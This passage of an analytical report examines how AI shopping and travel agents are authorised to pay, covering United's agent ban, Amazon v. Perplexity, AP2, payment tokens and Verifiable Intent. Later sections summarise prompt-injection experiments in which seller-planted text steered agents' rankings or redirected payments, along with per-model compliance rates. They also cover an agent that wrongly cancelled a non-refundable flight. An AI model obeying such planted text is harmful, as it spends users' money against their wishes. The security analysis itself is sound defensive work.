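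According to OpenAI's guide, OpenAI was not the merchant of record. Merchants used their own payment providers and handled these sales like any other online order. The merchant therefore both decided whether to accept the purchase and carried it out, while OpenAI controlled the screen where the customer saw it.

In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the feature. According to Forrester, citing The Information, merchants could now build their own apps inside ChatGPT or have ChatGPT send shoppers to their websites. OpenAI's statement to The Information included the words "temporary" and "scale back". Later that month OpenAI said the first version had not been flexible enough, and merchants would use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products.

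Few merchants had ever used it. The Information counted only a dozen live merchants from Shopify, which supplies software to online shops. Shopify had told Forrester a month earlier that the number was closer to 30 and rising, but either figure is a tiny fraction of the millions of merchants Shopify serves.

Demand seems to have been weak as well. In a Forrester survey from December 2025, 35% of Gen Z adults online in the US had used ChatGPT in the past month to search for products, though not necessarily to buy them, as had 32% of Millennials and 23% of Gen X. When Forrester asked regular users of AI assistants in the US, UK and Canada in March 2026 what they used them for, completing a purchase came last. Forrester attributes this to the complexity of payments, poor stock planning and how easily customers lose patience or trust during checkout. This is an analyst's interpretation, given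 without a figure for completed purchases.

Merchants kept control of payment throughout the episode, taking the payments both before and after March 2026. Only the checkout page moved, along with the chance to show the customer other products, sign her up for a loyalty scheme or collect data about her. At most, the episode suggests that leaving execution with the merchant isn't enough to make an in-chat checkout succeed.

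OpenAI is still pursuing agents that buy things. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports a broad strategic partnership between Mastercard and OpenAI. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) mentions OpenAI's "dots" and Meta's Muse as agents that consumers are turning to for tasks from researching products to making purchases.

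### An airline can keep the sale and still admit agents

The Travelport trial divided the work in a similar way for a flight, with the airline as the merchant. Booked AI's agent received the airline's fares through New Distribution Capability, an IATA standard that lets airlines send their own offers to outside sellers. FinWave Japan reports that no intermediary's checkout came between the airline and the traveller. The companies used existing distribution and payment systems, so the airline did not have to adopt a new checkout system for agents.

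Jordan expects AI agents to become a major channel for air travel and argues that airlines can use them without giving up control of sales or payment. Travelport makes money by connecting airlines to sellers, so he has an interest in persuading them. The trial supports a modest version of his claim, but the four companies have given no date for a commercial service. The trial purchase was also with a cooperative airline, so it's still unclear what happens if the fare changes partway through or the traveller wants a refund.

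### United's ban and the reasons behind it

United Airlines took the opposite course on 11 November 2026, a day before the Travelport announcement, by announcing restrictions on "unauthorized, third-party personal AI agents or assistants" (*United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). The restrictions apply on United's website and app, and to bookings through travel agencies and aggregators. United was the first US airline to impose such restrictions, according to Vasile's *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (2026).

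United put the ban into its contract of carriage, the terms that passengers accept when they buy a ticket. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes the new wording, which prohibits the use of AI agents to make, modify or service a ticket or to buy any other product. The definition of an agent includes browsers with AI features, and it applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". A traveller could therefore approve the exact flight and price, as the traveller in the Travelport trial did, and still break the contract if United had not authorised her agent. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reports that United reserves the right to cancel any reservation that breaches the ban.

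United gives two kinds of reason in its announcement, one of which is security. Customers who share their login details with an agent may expose sensitive information, and the agent may then make purchases they didn't intend, change their accounts or spend their miles. Smalley (2026), in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*, reports that Bank of America had warned customers a week earlier never to give agents their user IDs and passwords, and that banks and airlines find it increasingly hard to tell customers from their assistants.

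The worry is well founded for an agent that logs in as the customer. A password can't be limited to one flight at 500 euros, so the agent, or anyone who hijacks it, can do whatever the customer can do. An agent that goes through a travel agency can request a fare and present a payment token without using the traveller's airline password. Either kind of agent can buy the wrong flight, but a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the passenger would deal with much of that risk. United bans both kinds, even when the passenger has confirmed the purchase.

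United's other stated reason is regulatory. It warns that automated actions could violate the rules of the Federal Aviation Administration and the Department of Transportation. Its example is check-in, when a human must acknowledge that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. That is a good reason to keep agents from answering that question, but a weak reason to stop them from buying tickets, which may happen months earlier. An agent could buy the flight and leave the passenger to make the declaration herself. The announcement gives no example of a rule that an agent would break by making a booking.

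A third reason, which the announcement doesn't mention, is that United wants to avoid a new intermediary between itself and its customers. Cross attributes this aim to the airline's chief executive, Scott Kirby. Aviation Week describes a wider concern among airlines that they may lose influence over prices, paid extras and loyalty schemes if agents come to control shopping and booking. For example, an agent told to find a flight for at most 500 euros has no particular reason to consider United's seat upgrades.

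The commercial reason explains the breadth of the ban better than the other two. An agent that books through a travel agency, with no password and a properly approved payment, raises few of the security problems that United describes, but it still keeps United from dealing directly with the passenger. The security concerns can also be sincere, since an airline can worry about both stolen passwords and its margins. United's choice of which agents to authorise will be a fairer test. The word "unauthorized" implies that it can approve some, and it promises to keep evaluating how these tools interact with its services. If it accepts agents that promote its extras and rejects equally secure ones that don't, security will be a poor explanation.

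The ban may also be hard to enforce against the agents that matter most. Loosemore points out that an agent working inside the traveller's browser may look like the traveller. A blanket ban could therefore block the agents that identify themselves honestly, which are the easiest to supervise, and miss the others.

### What the traveller loses

The case against platform control starts from what a traveller wants an agent to do, which is compare every airline for her. If each airline accepts only its own assistant, she has to ask each assistant in turn, and the airlines have little reason to let them recommend a rival. Suppose the best flight costs 450 euros on an airline that bans outside agents, and the next best costs 480 euros elsewhere. Her agent can buy the second flight, which costs her 30 euros more, or send her a link to buy the first one herself, which is less convenient.

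Lock-in makes this worse over time. An airline that holds her saved card, her miles and her credit from a cancelled trip is already hard to leave, and it becomes harder to leave if only its own assistant can use them. The airline can also describe almost any restriction on rivals as protection for her account, so she has little way of knowing which restrictions really protect it.

But taking execution away from sellers would create another gatekeeper. An agent provider that owned the checkout could decide which merchants customers see and what each merchant pays to be shown. OpenAI opened its protocol to everyone but limited Instant Checkout in ChatGPT to approved partners. Forrester advises merchants never to depend entirely on one channel, and to keep their own checkout along with its data and margins. A merchant that can still take payments itself can much more easily leave an agent provider.

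A platform can issue its own tickets and take its own payments, which protects its inventory and gives it a last chance to refuse an order, and decide separately which agents may send it orders. The arguments about inventory and hijacked agents support keeping ticketing and payment on the platform, but have little bearing on which agents it should accept. Hoyles takes roughly this view of the airline industry. Airlines need to know who is acting for a customer and what that agent has permission to do, but agents will take part in any case, and the open question is how they and the airlines can build trust and make their systems work together. An airline that published its conditions and sold to any agent that met them would keep nearly all of the security benefits while leaving travellers a choice of agent.

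### Amazon on both sides of the question

Amazon runs an agent that buys from other shops and has also sued a company whose agent buys from Amazon.

Amazon began testing its own agent, Buy for Me, with some US customers in April 2025. The Amazon app shows products from other brands' websites, and the customer confirms the order and payment method there. The agent then enters the customer's name, address and payment details at the brand's checkout. The brand delivers the product and handles returns and customer service. Amazon, which operates the agent, therefore places the order, but the brand still makes the sale.

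Some of those shops had never agreed to take part. In January 2026, small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking, including some that were out of stock. Such errors are to be expected when an agent works from a copy of a shop's catalogue. Amazon replied that shops could opt out.

The lawsuit concerns the AI company Perplexity's browser, Comet, whose built-in agent can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued in a federal court in California in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had disguised the agent as ordinary browsing and kept sending it after Amazon objected. Amazon relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised computer access, and on a similar Californian law. Perplexity argues that an agent acting on a user's instructions has the same permission as the user, and that Amazon mainly wants people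 to keep seeing its advertisements.

Both companies' agents place orders on someone else's website, so the four purchases in this section differ less in who takes the money than in whether the seller agreed to deal with the agent:

| Purchase | Agent provider | Who charges the customer | Did the seller agree to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout | OpenAI | The merchant | Yes, as an approved partner |
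| Travelport trial | Booked AI | The airline | Yes |
| Buy for Me | Amazon | The other shop | Not always; it can opt out |
| Comet on Amazon | Perplexity | Amazon | No |

In March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while the case continues. The judge found that Amazon was likely to show that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. On that view, a user's permission is not enough once the platform has refused. Later that month the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused the order while it considered Perplexity's challenge. As of the end of March, no court had finally decided the case.

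An older decision of the same appeals court helps Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company called Power had logged in to people's Facebook accounts with their consent. The court accepted that this consent might have been enough at first, but ruled that it was not enough after Facebook wrote to Power telling it to stop. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which may throw him out despite the friend's permission.

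Perplexity argues that Comet is more like the friend herself than a visitor with her key, because it works in her own browser on her instructions. If the courts accept that, a platform in Amazon's position would have to rely on technical barriers and on its contracts with customers, as United does in part. If they don't, a platform could use computer-access law to block any agent it had told to stay out, whether the platform's motive was security or advertising. Either ruling would apply only in the United States, so it would not settle whether a European airline may refuse our traveller's agent.

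## What must the authorising component guarantee?

The authorising component must guarantee that an approval came from the user, covers the specific purchase and is still in force when somebody relies on it. Approval for a payment needs seven things: an authenticated user, an exact or bounded action, an amount limit, a named payee or list of payees, an expiry, a way to revoke it, and a record that the agent can't create by itself. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides most of these through signed mandates, but it leaves revocation largely to the company that runs the agent.

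### From an instruction to a permission

"Buy one flight for at most 500 euros" would be enough for a human assistant who knows the traveller's plans. A payment system needs more, as becomes clear from what could happen if any one property were missing:

| Property | In the example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated user | The traveller confirms with her fingerprint | Anyone who can type into the chat spends her money |
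| Exact or bounded action | One ticket, on either of two listed flights | The agent buys a 480-euro flight to the wrong city |
| Amount limit | 500 euros in total | The agent pays 620 euros |
| Named payee | One airline | A fraudulent website collects 499 euros |
| Expiry | One hour | The agent buys the flight next month |
| Revocation | She can cancel until the airline issues the ticket | The agent buys the flight after she changes her mind |
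| Record the agent can't create | A signature made with a key that the model can't use | A hijacked model writes "the user approved this fare" |

Some of these properties depend on each other. A limit of 500 euros per ticket doesn't cap total spending unless the number of tickets is also limited, and reliable revocation matters far more for a permission that lasts a month than for one that lasts ten minutes. A drawback of narrow permissions is that the agent has to go back to the traveller whenever the flight she approved sells out.

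The agent may still draft the permission, but the draft must have no force until the traveller approves it somewhere the model doesn't control.

### AP2's five roles

Google proposed AP2 in September 2025 with PayPal and other companies. In *Agent Payments Protocol*, written for PayPal, Mehrotra (2025) describes the first version, which had Cart, Intent and Payment Mandates. Version 0.2 has only a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate, so older accounts of AP2 use different names. Work on the standard now continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards.

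AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, the hijacking of a model by hostile text. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* therefore counts every language model and agent as a potential attacker, including the one working for the traveller. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

| Role | Who could play it | What it does | What it must verify |
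|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | The traveller's AI agent | Finds the flight, drafts the mandates and presents them | Nothing that the others rely on |
| Trusted surface | A confirmation screen in the agent's app, or a wallet app | Shows the terms to the traveller and creates the signed mandates | Her identity and consent |
| Merchant | The airline | Signs the order and completes the sale | The Checkout Mandate |
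| Credential provider | Her digital wallet | Releases a payment token | The Payment Mandate |
| Merchant payment processor | The airline's payment company | Processes the payment | That the token belongs to this order |

The card network may verify the Payment Mandate too. One company can play several or all of the five roles, but it takes on the duties of each. A company can also delegate a check, as when an airline has its payment processor verify the Checkout Mandate.

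A language model must not run the trusted surface. If it did, a hijacked model might show the traveller a fare of 480 euros while getting her signature for 4,800. The airline, the wallet and the payment processor may use language models to communicate, but AP2 requires them to verify in deterministic code.

### One hash connects the order to the payment

Before anyone can approve a final purchase, the airline creates and signs a checkout, which is the complete order with its price. The signature lets other parties confirm that the airline issued exactly this order. The system then computes a hash of the signed checkout. A hash is a short string calculated from a longer text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different hash.

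The Checkout Mandate contains the signed checkout and its hash. The Payment Mandate contains the payee, the amount, the card and the same hash, under the name "transaction_id". If J is the signed checkout and H is the hash function, a valid pair of mandates satisfies

checkout_hash = H(J) = transaction_id

An attacker who steals a Payment Mandate for a 480-euro flight can't use it to pay for a different order, because the hashes won't match. The airline also has to compare the hash with its latest version of the checkout. If the fare rises to 490 euros and the airline signs a new checkout, approval of the old one no longer works, even though 490 is within the traveller's limit.

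Using two mandates limits what each company learns. The wallet and the card network see that the traveller is paying an airline 480 euros, but they needn't see where she is flying. The airline needs the flight details but not her spending limit, so it can't use the limit to raise the fare to 499 euros. An airline that processes its own payments may see both.

Even a hash could reveal an itinerary if someone hashed many likely orders and looked for a match. AP2 therefore requires the airline's signature to include a random element, which gives identical orders different hashes.

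### Approving a purchase or approving limits

AP2 has two modes. In direct mode, also called "human present", the traveller approves the final order:

1. The agent puts together a booking, and the airline signs a checkout for 480 euros.
2. The agent chooses one of the cards in the traveller's wallet and drafts both mandates.
3. The trusted surface shows her the flight, price and card. She confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
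4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which verifies it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the airline.
6. The airline compares the mandate with its current order and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
8. The airline and the payment processor return signed receipts.

AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout can often replace this mode, because the traveller sees and approves the final order either way. Mandates are more useful when she isn't there to approve the order.

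In autonomous ("human not present") mode, the traveller signs two open mandates in advance. Each contains constraints, such as a maximum price, and the public key of the agent that may use it. The agent must first tell her what it understands the task to be, and she confirms it on the trusted surface, after which she can leave.

When the agent finds a suitable flight, it uses its own key to sign two closed mandates, which describe one specific order and payment. It presents them with the open mandates. The wallet and the airline each check that the traveller's permission names this agent's key and that the purchase satisfies every constraint. The agent can therefore use her permission but can't extend it by signing. AP2 also forbids the agent from presenting the same open mandate again unless the earlier attempt was rejected.

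The agent's key also needs protection. AP2 suggests letting the model request a signature through a software tool, where deterministic code checks the closed mandate before signing it. A hijacked model could then request a signature on a bad mandate but wouldn't hold the key.

It also matters whose key signs for the traveller, and AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer that sellers trust, such as her bank, gives her a credential, and her wallet signs mandates with the credential's key. In the other, the agent provider signs with its own key after obtaining her consent on its own screen. The second arrangement is simpler because she needs no credential in advance, but every airline must decide which agent providers to trust. The signature also proves less, because the airline receives only the provider's assurance that she agreed. AP2 requires the provider to keep its signing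 key where the agent can't reach it.

### The 500-euro flight, field by field

Suppose the traveller uses autonomous mode and will accept either of two flights on the imaginary airline Example Air. At 10:00 she signs these open mandates:

| Field | Open Checkout Mandate | Open Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Type | mandate.checkout.open.1 | mandate.payment.open.1 |
| Items | One ticket: flight EA214 or EA218 on 12 March | None |
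| Seller or payee | Example Air | Example Air |
| Amount | None | At most 50,000 cents, in euros |
| Card | None | Card ending 4242 |
| Link | None | Hash of the open Checkout Mandate |
| Who may use it | Holder of the agent's key | Holder of the agent's key |
| Expiry | 11:00 | 11:00 |

At 10:20 the agent finds a seat on EA214 for 480 euros. Example Air signs the checkout, and the agent signs the closed mandates:

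| Field | Closed Checkout Mandate | Closed Payment Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Type | mandate.checkout.1 | mandate.payment.1 |
| Purchase | Example Air's signed checkout: one ticket on EA214, 480 euros | 48,000 cents, in euros, to Example Air |
| Card | None | Card ending 4242 |
| Hash of the signed checkout | 7f3a… | 7f3a… |
| Link to her permission | Hash of the open Checkout Mandate | Hash of the open Payment Mandate |

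The outcome depends on the price and what else is in the order. The last column covers an order to which the airline has added a paid seat as a separate item.

| Check | Who makes it | Flight at 480 euros | Flight at 530 euros | Flight at 480 euros plus a 15-euro seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One listed flight and nothing else | Airline | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Payee and card are on her lists | Wallet | Pass | Pass | Pass |
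| Total is at most 50,000 cents | Wallet | Pass (48,000) | Fail (53,000) | Pass (49,500) |

At 530 euros, the wallet does not release a payment token and returns a signed receipt with an error. AP2 has one error code that ends the attempt and another that lets the agent bring the traveller back to approve the purchase directly. Its definitions don't make it entirely clear which code applies when the only problem is that the price is too high. If she approves 530 euros, she signs new closed mandates for that exact order, so nobody has to make an exception to her old limit.

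The 15-euro seat is within her budget but outside her permission. For the item check, let R be the number of items she asked for, K the number in the order, and F the most items that the airline can match to her list without using any item twice. The order passes only if

F = R = K

Here F and R are 1 but K is 2, so the airline must refuse the order. The wallet can't catch this because it doesn't see the items, so the check falls to the airline even though it benefits from the extra sale.

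These mandates use the constraints that AP2 already defines, which suit products such as shoes better than flights. The constraints identify acceptable items by product code, so Example Air must give each flight a code that stays the same between 10:00 and 10:20. AP2 defines no constraint for "any direct flight to Rome on Friday" or "any airline". Others can add constraints by publishing a name, a format and a checking method for each. A verifier must treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed. This is the safe default, but a detailed permission will work only with sellers whose software supports it.

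The payee and currency fields can also block purchases that the traveller would have wanted. If a travel agency is the merchant of record and her list contains only the airline, the payment fails. Payment for a 450-dollar fare also fails, because AP2 requires the currencies to match and doesn't convert between them.

Even the limit can be misread. AP2 specifies the maximum in whole cents, but the example beside that rule uses 100.50. A developer who took 50000 to mean euros would raise the traveller's limit from €500 to €50,000.

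### Expiry and revocation

AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest life that lets the agent finish its task. The sample mandates in its documentation last one hour. That is long enough to buy a flight the traveller wants now, but too short if she wants the agent to buy one only if the price falls during the next three weeks.

Revocation matters more for longer tasks. AP2 says that the agent provider should let users manage active mandates and should notify them even when the agent is acting alone. But the checks that AP2 lists for the airline and the wallet don't cover whether the traveller has withdrawn her permission. If she presses "cancel" at 10:05, the signed mandate still looks valid until 11:00.

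Cancelling can still work if the agent provider controls the agent's key and stops using it, because nobody can sign the closed mandates without that key. The wallet can also invalidate a payment token it has already issued. In both cases the user depends on a company acting on her request in time, whereas the amount limit works without any further action from her.

### The Agentic Commerce Protocol's payment token

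The one-time token behind Instant Checkout puts the limits on the means of payment. The agent provider sets them in an "allowance", which it sends with the card details when it requests the token. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, every allowance contains six fields. For the 480-euro flight, they might be:

- **Reason:** one_time, the only value that the protocol supports
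- **Maximum amount:** 48,000 cents
- **Currency:** euros
- **Checkout session:** the airline's reference for this order
- **Merchant:** Example Air
- **Expiry:** 10:35

The payment processor can enforce these limits without understanding the traveller's instruction or trusting the agent's account of it.

The token proves much less about the traveller than a mandate does, because the request has no field for her signature. The agent provider identifies itself with a secret key issued for the service, and may sign the request, but neither step shows that she approved anything. The payment processor learns only that OpenAI, for example, allowed one charge of up to 480 euros. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes the purchase as user-approved, but the processor has to trust OpenAI that this happened.

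The token also identifies the checkout session but doesn't include a hash of the order. If the airline changed the flight but kept the same session and price, these six fields wouldn't reveal the change, whereas AP2's hash would.

Tokens are easier to cancel, however, because the payment company keeps a record of each one and can change its status. Stripe's Shared Payment Token can be revoked at any time, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* includes fields for when and why a token stopped working. Its sample token has a 10-dollar limit and expires after 24 hours.

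Tokens and mandates can work together. AP2's wallet releases a payment token only after verifying the Payment Mandate, so a company could use the mandate to establish what the traveller allowed and the token to limit what the merchant can charge.

### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and published in March 2026, is closer to AP2. It connects the purchase to a particular cardholder through a chain of signatures. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, describes three layers:

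| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The user's email address, the last four digits of her card and the public key of her device | One year |
| 2 | The user's device | Either the final purchase, or her constraints and the agent's public key | 15 minutes for a final purchase; 24 hours to 30 days for constraints |
| 3 | The agent | The final payment for the card network and the final order for the merchant | 5 minutes |

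Each layer contains the key that must sign the next one. If the agent buys the 480-euro flight, the card network can check the agent's signature against the key in layer 2, and the traveller's signature against the key in layer 1. A hijacked agent can't change 500 to 5,000 in layer 2 because it doesn't have the key stored in her device. When she approves the final purchase herself, there is no third layer. The FIDO Alliance describes a biometric step that she must complete before the agent can buy anything.

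Like AP2, Verifiable Intent uses a shared hash to connect the payment to the order, and each company sees only the part it needs. The main difference is that AP2 lets an agent provider vouch for the user, while Verifiable Intent's chain of trust starts with a credential provider that has tied her card to her device. The credential gives a card network better evidence that the cardholder took part, but she must already have it.

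Layer 2 lasts long enough for an agent to watch fares for a month, but this also gives an attacker a month to misuse the permission. Layer 3, however, lasts only about five minutes after the agent signs it. Mastercard leaves key management out of the specification, so the security of the chain depends partly on how each company stores its keys.

Mastercard also separates constraints that software can enforce, such as the amount and the payee, from descriptions that only provide context, such as a product's name or colour. If "direct flight" appears only in the description, a flight with two stops can pass the checks. *Verifiable Intent* (Borthwick and Msebenzi, 2026), a proposed extension, points out that the constraints cover the transaction but not the circumstances around it, such as whether a venue is open. A traveller's permission to fly to a trade fair would remain valid even if the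 organisers cancelled the fair.

### What each approval proves, and to whom

Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's announcement, says that Verifiable Intent gives consumers, merchants and issuers proof of authorisation. That proof can cover either the final purchase or only the limits, and the three systems differ in who stands behind it:

| Approval | What it proves | Who can verify it |
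|---|---|---|
| AP2, direct mode | The traveller, or an agent provider vouching for her, approved this order at 480 euros | The airline verifies the order; the wallet, network and payment processor verify the payment |
| AP2, autonomous mode | She, or the provider vouching for her, approved limits that this purchase satisfies | The same companies, each for its own part |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol token | The agent provider allowed one charge of up to 480 euros by this airline | The payment processor |
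| Verifiable Intent | The holder of a recognised card credential approved this purchase, or limits that it satisfies | The card network verifies the payment; the airline verifies the order |

A signature proves that the traveller approved the terms, but not that she understood them or that the agent chose well. It also can't show whether she has since changed her mind. To check that, a verifier needs a record it can look up. One possibility is the proposed Intent Services from EMVCo, which develops technical standards for card payments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), these services would let companies register, retrieve and manage a consumer's authorisation before, during and after a payment. If the wallet had to check such a record before releasing a token, the traveller could withdraw her permission at 10:05 without relying on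 her agent provider to pass on the message.

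## Does a valid approval show that the user wanted this purchase?

A valid approval does not show that the user wanted the purchase. The traveller may have approved the terms because her agent misread her request, a seller's text misled the agent, or the screen left out something that would have changed her mind. The signature is genuine in all three cases, so every later check succeeds. Limits set in advance and clearer approval screens both help, but in experiments people still approved many actions that went against or beyond the instructions.

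### Approving the wrong thing in good faith

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, recorded a simple case while testing agents in a simulated airline. The customer, played by a language model, wanted to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to New York's LaGuardia airport, but only if the booking was refundable. It was an uninsured economy booking more than 24 hours old, which the airline's rules did not allow the customer to cancel. The agent treated it as though it were still inside the 24-hour refund window. The customer approved the cancellation, believing a full refund was available, and the agent cancelled the flight. An investigator would later find that the right customer had clearly agreed to cancel the right booking.

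An approval request can also be accurate but leave out what the user would lose. In another example from Wang and colleagues, a customer pays a 348-dollar fare with a 500-dollar airline certificate and forfeits the remaining 152 dollars. The prompt "Pay for this flight with your certificate?" describes the action correctly but omits the loss. Our traveller could face the same problem with a 480-euro Economy Light ticket. If she sees only the flight and the price, she won't know that she is giving up any refund.

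*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent drafting a mandate may fill in missing limits itself instead of asking the user, which can make the permission too broad. The summary on the user's screen may also differ from the fields that the signature covers.

### Misleading the agent before anyone signs

Sellers write much of the text that a shopping agent reads. Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested in January 2026 whether a seller could use that text to steer an agent built on AP2 version 0.1. Their system had four agents, all running Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash model, and the user approved each mandate. The shopper asked for basketball shoes for outdoor use. There were ten trials in each of three conditions:

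| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary product descriptions | No irrelevant product came first |
| A seller plants instructions in a product description | That product came first in all 10 trials, and in 6 it clearly conflicted with the shopper's wishes, such as a preferred brand |
| A malicious user asks for other customers' data | The agent exposed another customer's data in 2 trials and partly attempted to in 3 more |

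The attacks didn't break AP2's signatures, but ranking a product first doesn't complete a sale. The shopper still sees the shoes and the price before signing, and Debi and colleagues didn't test whether a person would notice anything wrong. A shopper might well notice the wrong brand but couldn't tell that the agent had passed over a better pair.

The choice of model also matters a great deal. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) reports a separate experiment, without AP2, in which text planted in a service's description told agents to send the payment to a different address. Louck tested eight models 180 times each. Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini complied every time and GPT-4o in 68% of trials, while Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. The seller's perfect score in the shoe experiment therefore probably depended partly on the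 model. Never complying in Louck's test doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, because the test used three fixed wordings and a real seller could keep rewriting the text until it worked.

### Faults in the sample code and gaps in the design

Louck's main study, from July 2026, looked for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit whichever model the agent runs. Across three platforms for agent commerce, Louck counted 33, of which 14 were in the sample code for AP2 version 0.2.0. They fall into three groups:

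| Where the fault lies | Number | Example | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python sample only | 3 | The merchant's software answers callers without checking who they are | Developers who use the Python sample; the version in the Go language gets these right |
| Both samples, or code they share | 8 | The software doesn't check whether a payment token has been revoked | Developers who reuse either sample |
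| AP2 specification | 3 | Nothing ties the email address in a request to the user | The people who maintain AP2 |

The other two gaps in the specification concern stale one-time codes, which are meant to stop someone from reusing an old message, and limits on who may receive the money. The second gap is presumably smaller than it sounds, because AP2 already makes the wallet check any list of payees.

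Louck argues that the eleven weaknesses in the last two groups persist regardless of implementation. That is true of the two published samples, but a company that writes its own software can avoid the eight coding faults. Only three of the 14 weaknesses are design faults. Louck established 13 of the 14 from the code alone and also confirmed one on a running system. Google's reward programme for open-source flaws declined the AP2 submissions, which neither confirms nor refutes them.

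Even if all 14 were fixed, the seller's shoes would still be at the top of the list. In an analysis of AP2 version 0.2 published in August 2026, Aviv and colleagues assumed that companies follow its technical requirements and that nobody can break its cryptography. They still found 48 threats, including ten in which a mandate comes to mean something other than what the user intended. Many depend on choices that AP2 leaves to each company, such as whether the buyer's and seller's agents share the same tools.

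Eight of the 48 threats reached a rating of "High" in at least one of the five arrangements that Aviv and colleagues considered. The score averages a standard measure of software severity with a measure of how much the use of AI agents makes matters worse, then multiplies the result by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations and haven't occurred in real use. For misleading text that reaches an agent before signing, the calculation is

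(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

where "High" begins at 7.0. Eight independent experts who applied the same scoring arrived at the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. This shows that the scoring is fairly consistent, but it doesn't measure how often such attacks would happen or succeed. No complete public AP2 system existed to test, so Aviv and colleagues built their own and demonstrated five attacks on it.

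In one demonstration, a user wants a camera for at most 50 dollars. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need permission for up to 80 dollars and that the payee will be settled at checkout. An earlier change to the agent's instructions has weakened the check that should flag these terms. The approval screen shows the user the 80-dollar ceiling and the unrestricted payee, but presents them as leeway for checkout. She approves, and the merchant charges 80 dollars for the same camera.

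Aviv and colleagues recommend that a seller's text may supply a price but never a reason to raise a limit, and that the approval screen reject any maximum above the user's own. Under that rule, no explanation from an airline could raise our traveller's limit from 500 euros to 800. But the rule needs a trustworthy record of her limit. If the screen gets the limit only from the agent, a misled agent can report the wrong one, so it would be safer for her to enter it herself.

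Even without these improvements, a correctly drafted mandate limits the damage. A misled agent might buy the traveller a 499-euro ticket when a better one costs 420 euros, but it couldn't exceed her spending limit.

### Showing the exact action and its consequences

Authorization Closure Graph, the system that Wang and colleagues propose, tries to make an approval cover the consequences of an action as well as the action itself. It keeps a record of what the user has allowed, what the airline's systems report, and what follows from the two. Each consequence gets a permission value of 1 or 0, which the system calculates in one of three ways:

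| Type of consequence | Permission | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adds nothing new | c × p | The airport code for the city she named |
| Must stay within a limit | c × b × p | A 480-euro payment under a 500-euro limit |
| Needs its own approval | c × q | Losing 152 dollars of a certificate |

Here c is 1 if the information is current, p is 1 if the user has authorised everything the consequence's permission depends on, b is 1 if the amount is within her limit, and q is 1 if she has approved this exact consequence. If the fare rises from 480 to 530 euros, b becomes 0 and the payment is no longer permitted. The 152-dollar loss is not permitted until the customer accepts it, even if they have already approved the booking and the use of the certificate.

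If a fact is missing, the system looks it up. If an approval is missing, it asks the user for that approval alone. It blocks any action that breaks the airline's rules, even if the user agrees to it. In the Philadelphia case, the agent using this system found that the booking was ineligible, left it alone and offered to pass the customer to a human. Checking the booking against the airline's rules prevented the mistake. A confirmation screen by itself might not have, since the customer had been willing to say yes.

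When an action needs approval, software separate from the agent builds the confirmation screen, so the agent doesn't describe its own action. The screen shows the exact action with all its details, and any consequences that need approval, such as a charge or refund. The user must reply CONFIRM to approve, and the system treats any other reply as ordinary conversation. Each confirmation allows the action once. If the action or its consequences change, the user must approve the new version.

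Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a customer who has a basic economy ticket from Newark to Los Angeles and wants to switch to a nonstop flight. The customer asks to upgrade the cabin first and then change the flight, and to confirm each step separately.

| Step | What the customer approves | Effect on the customer's money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cabin upgrade on the original flights | Pays 396 dollars |
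| 2 | A change to the nonstop flight | Receives 510 dollars |
| Both steps | | Receives 114 dollars |

The first approval is used up once the upgrade goes through. The system then reads the changed booking, checks whether the rules allow the new flight, and asks for a second approval. A single request to approve "a 114-dollar refund" would be correct if both steps succeeded. But if the flight change failed, the customer would have paid 396 dollars for a better cabin on flights they were trying to leave. Separate approvals make the customer aware of that risk but don't remove it, because the first payment still comes before the second step. It also helped that the customer had learned of the overall refund before accepting the charge.

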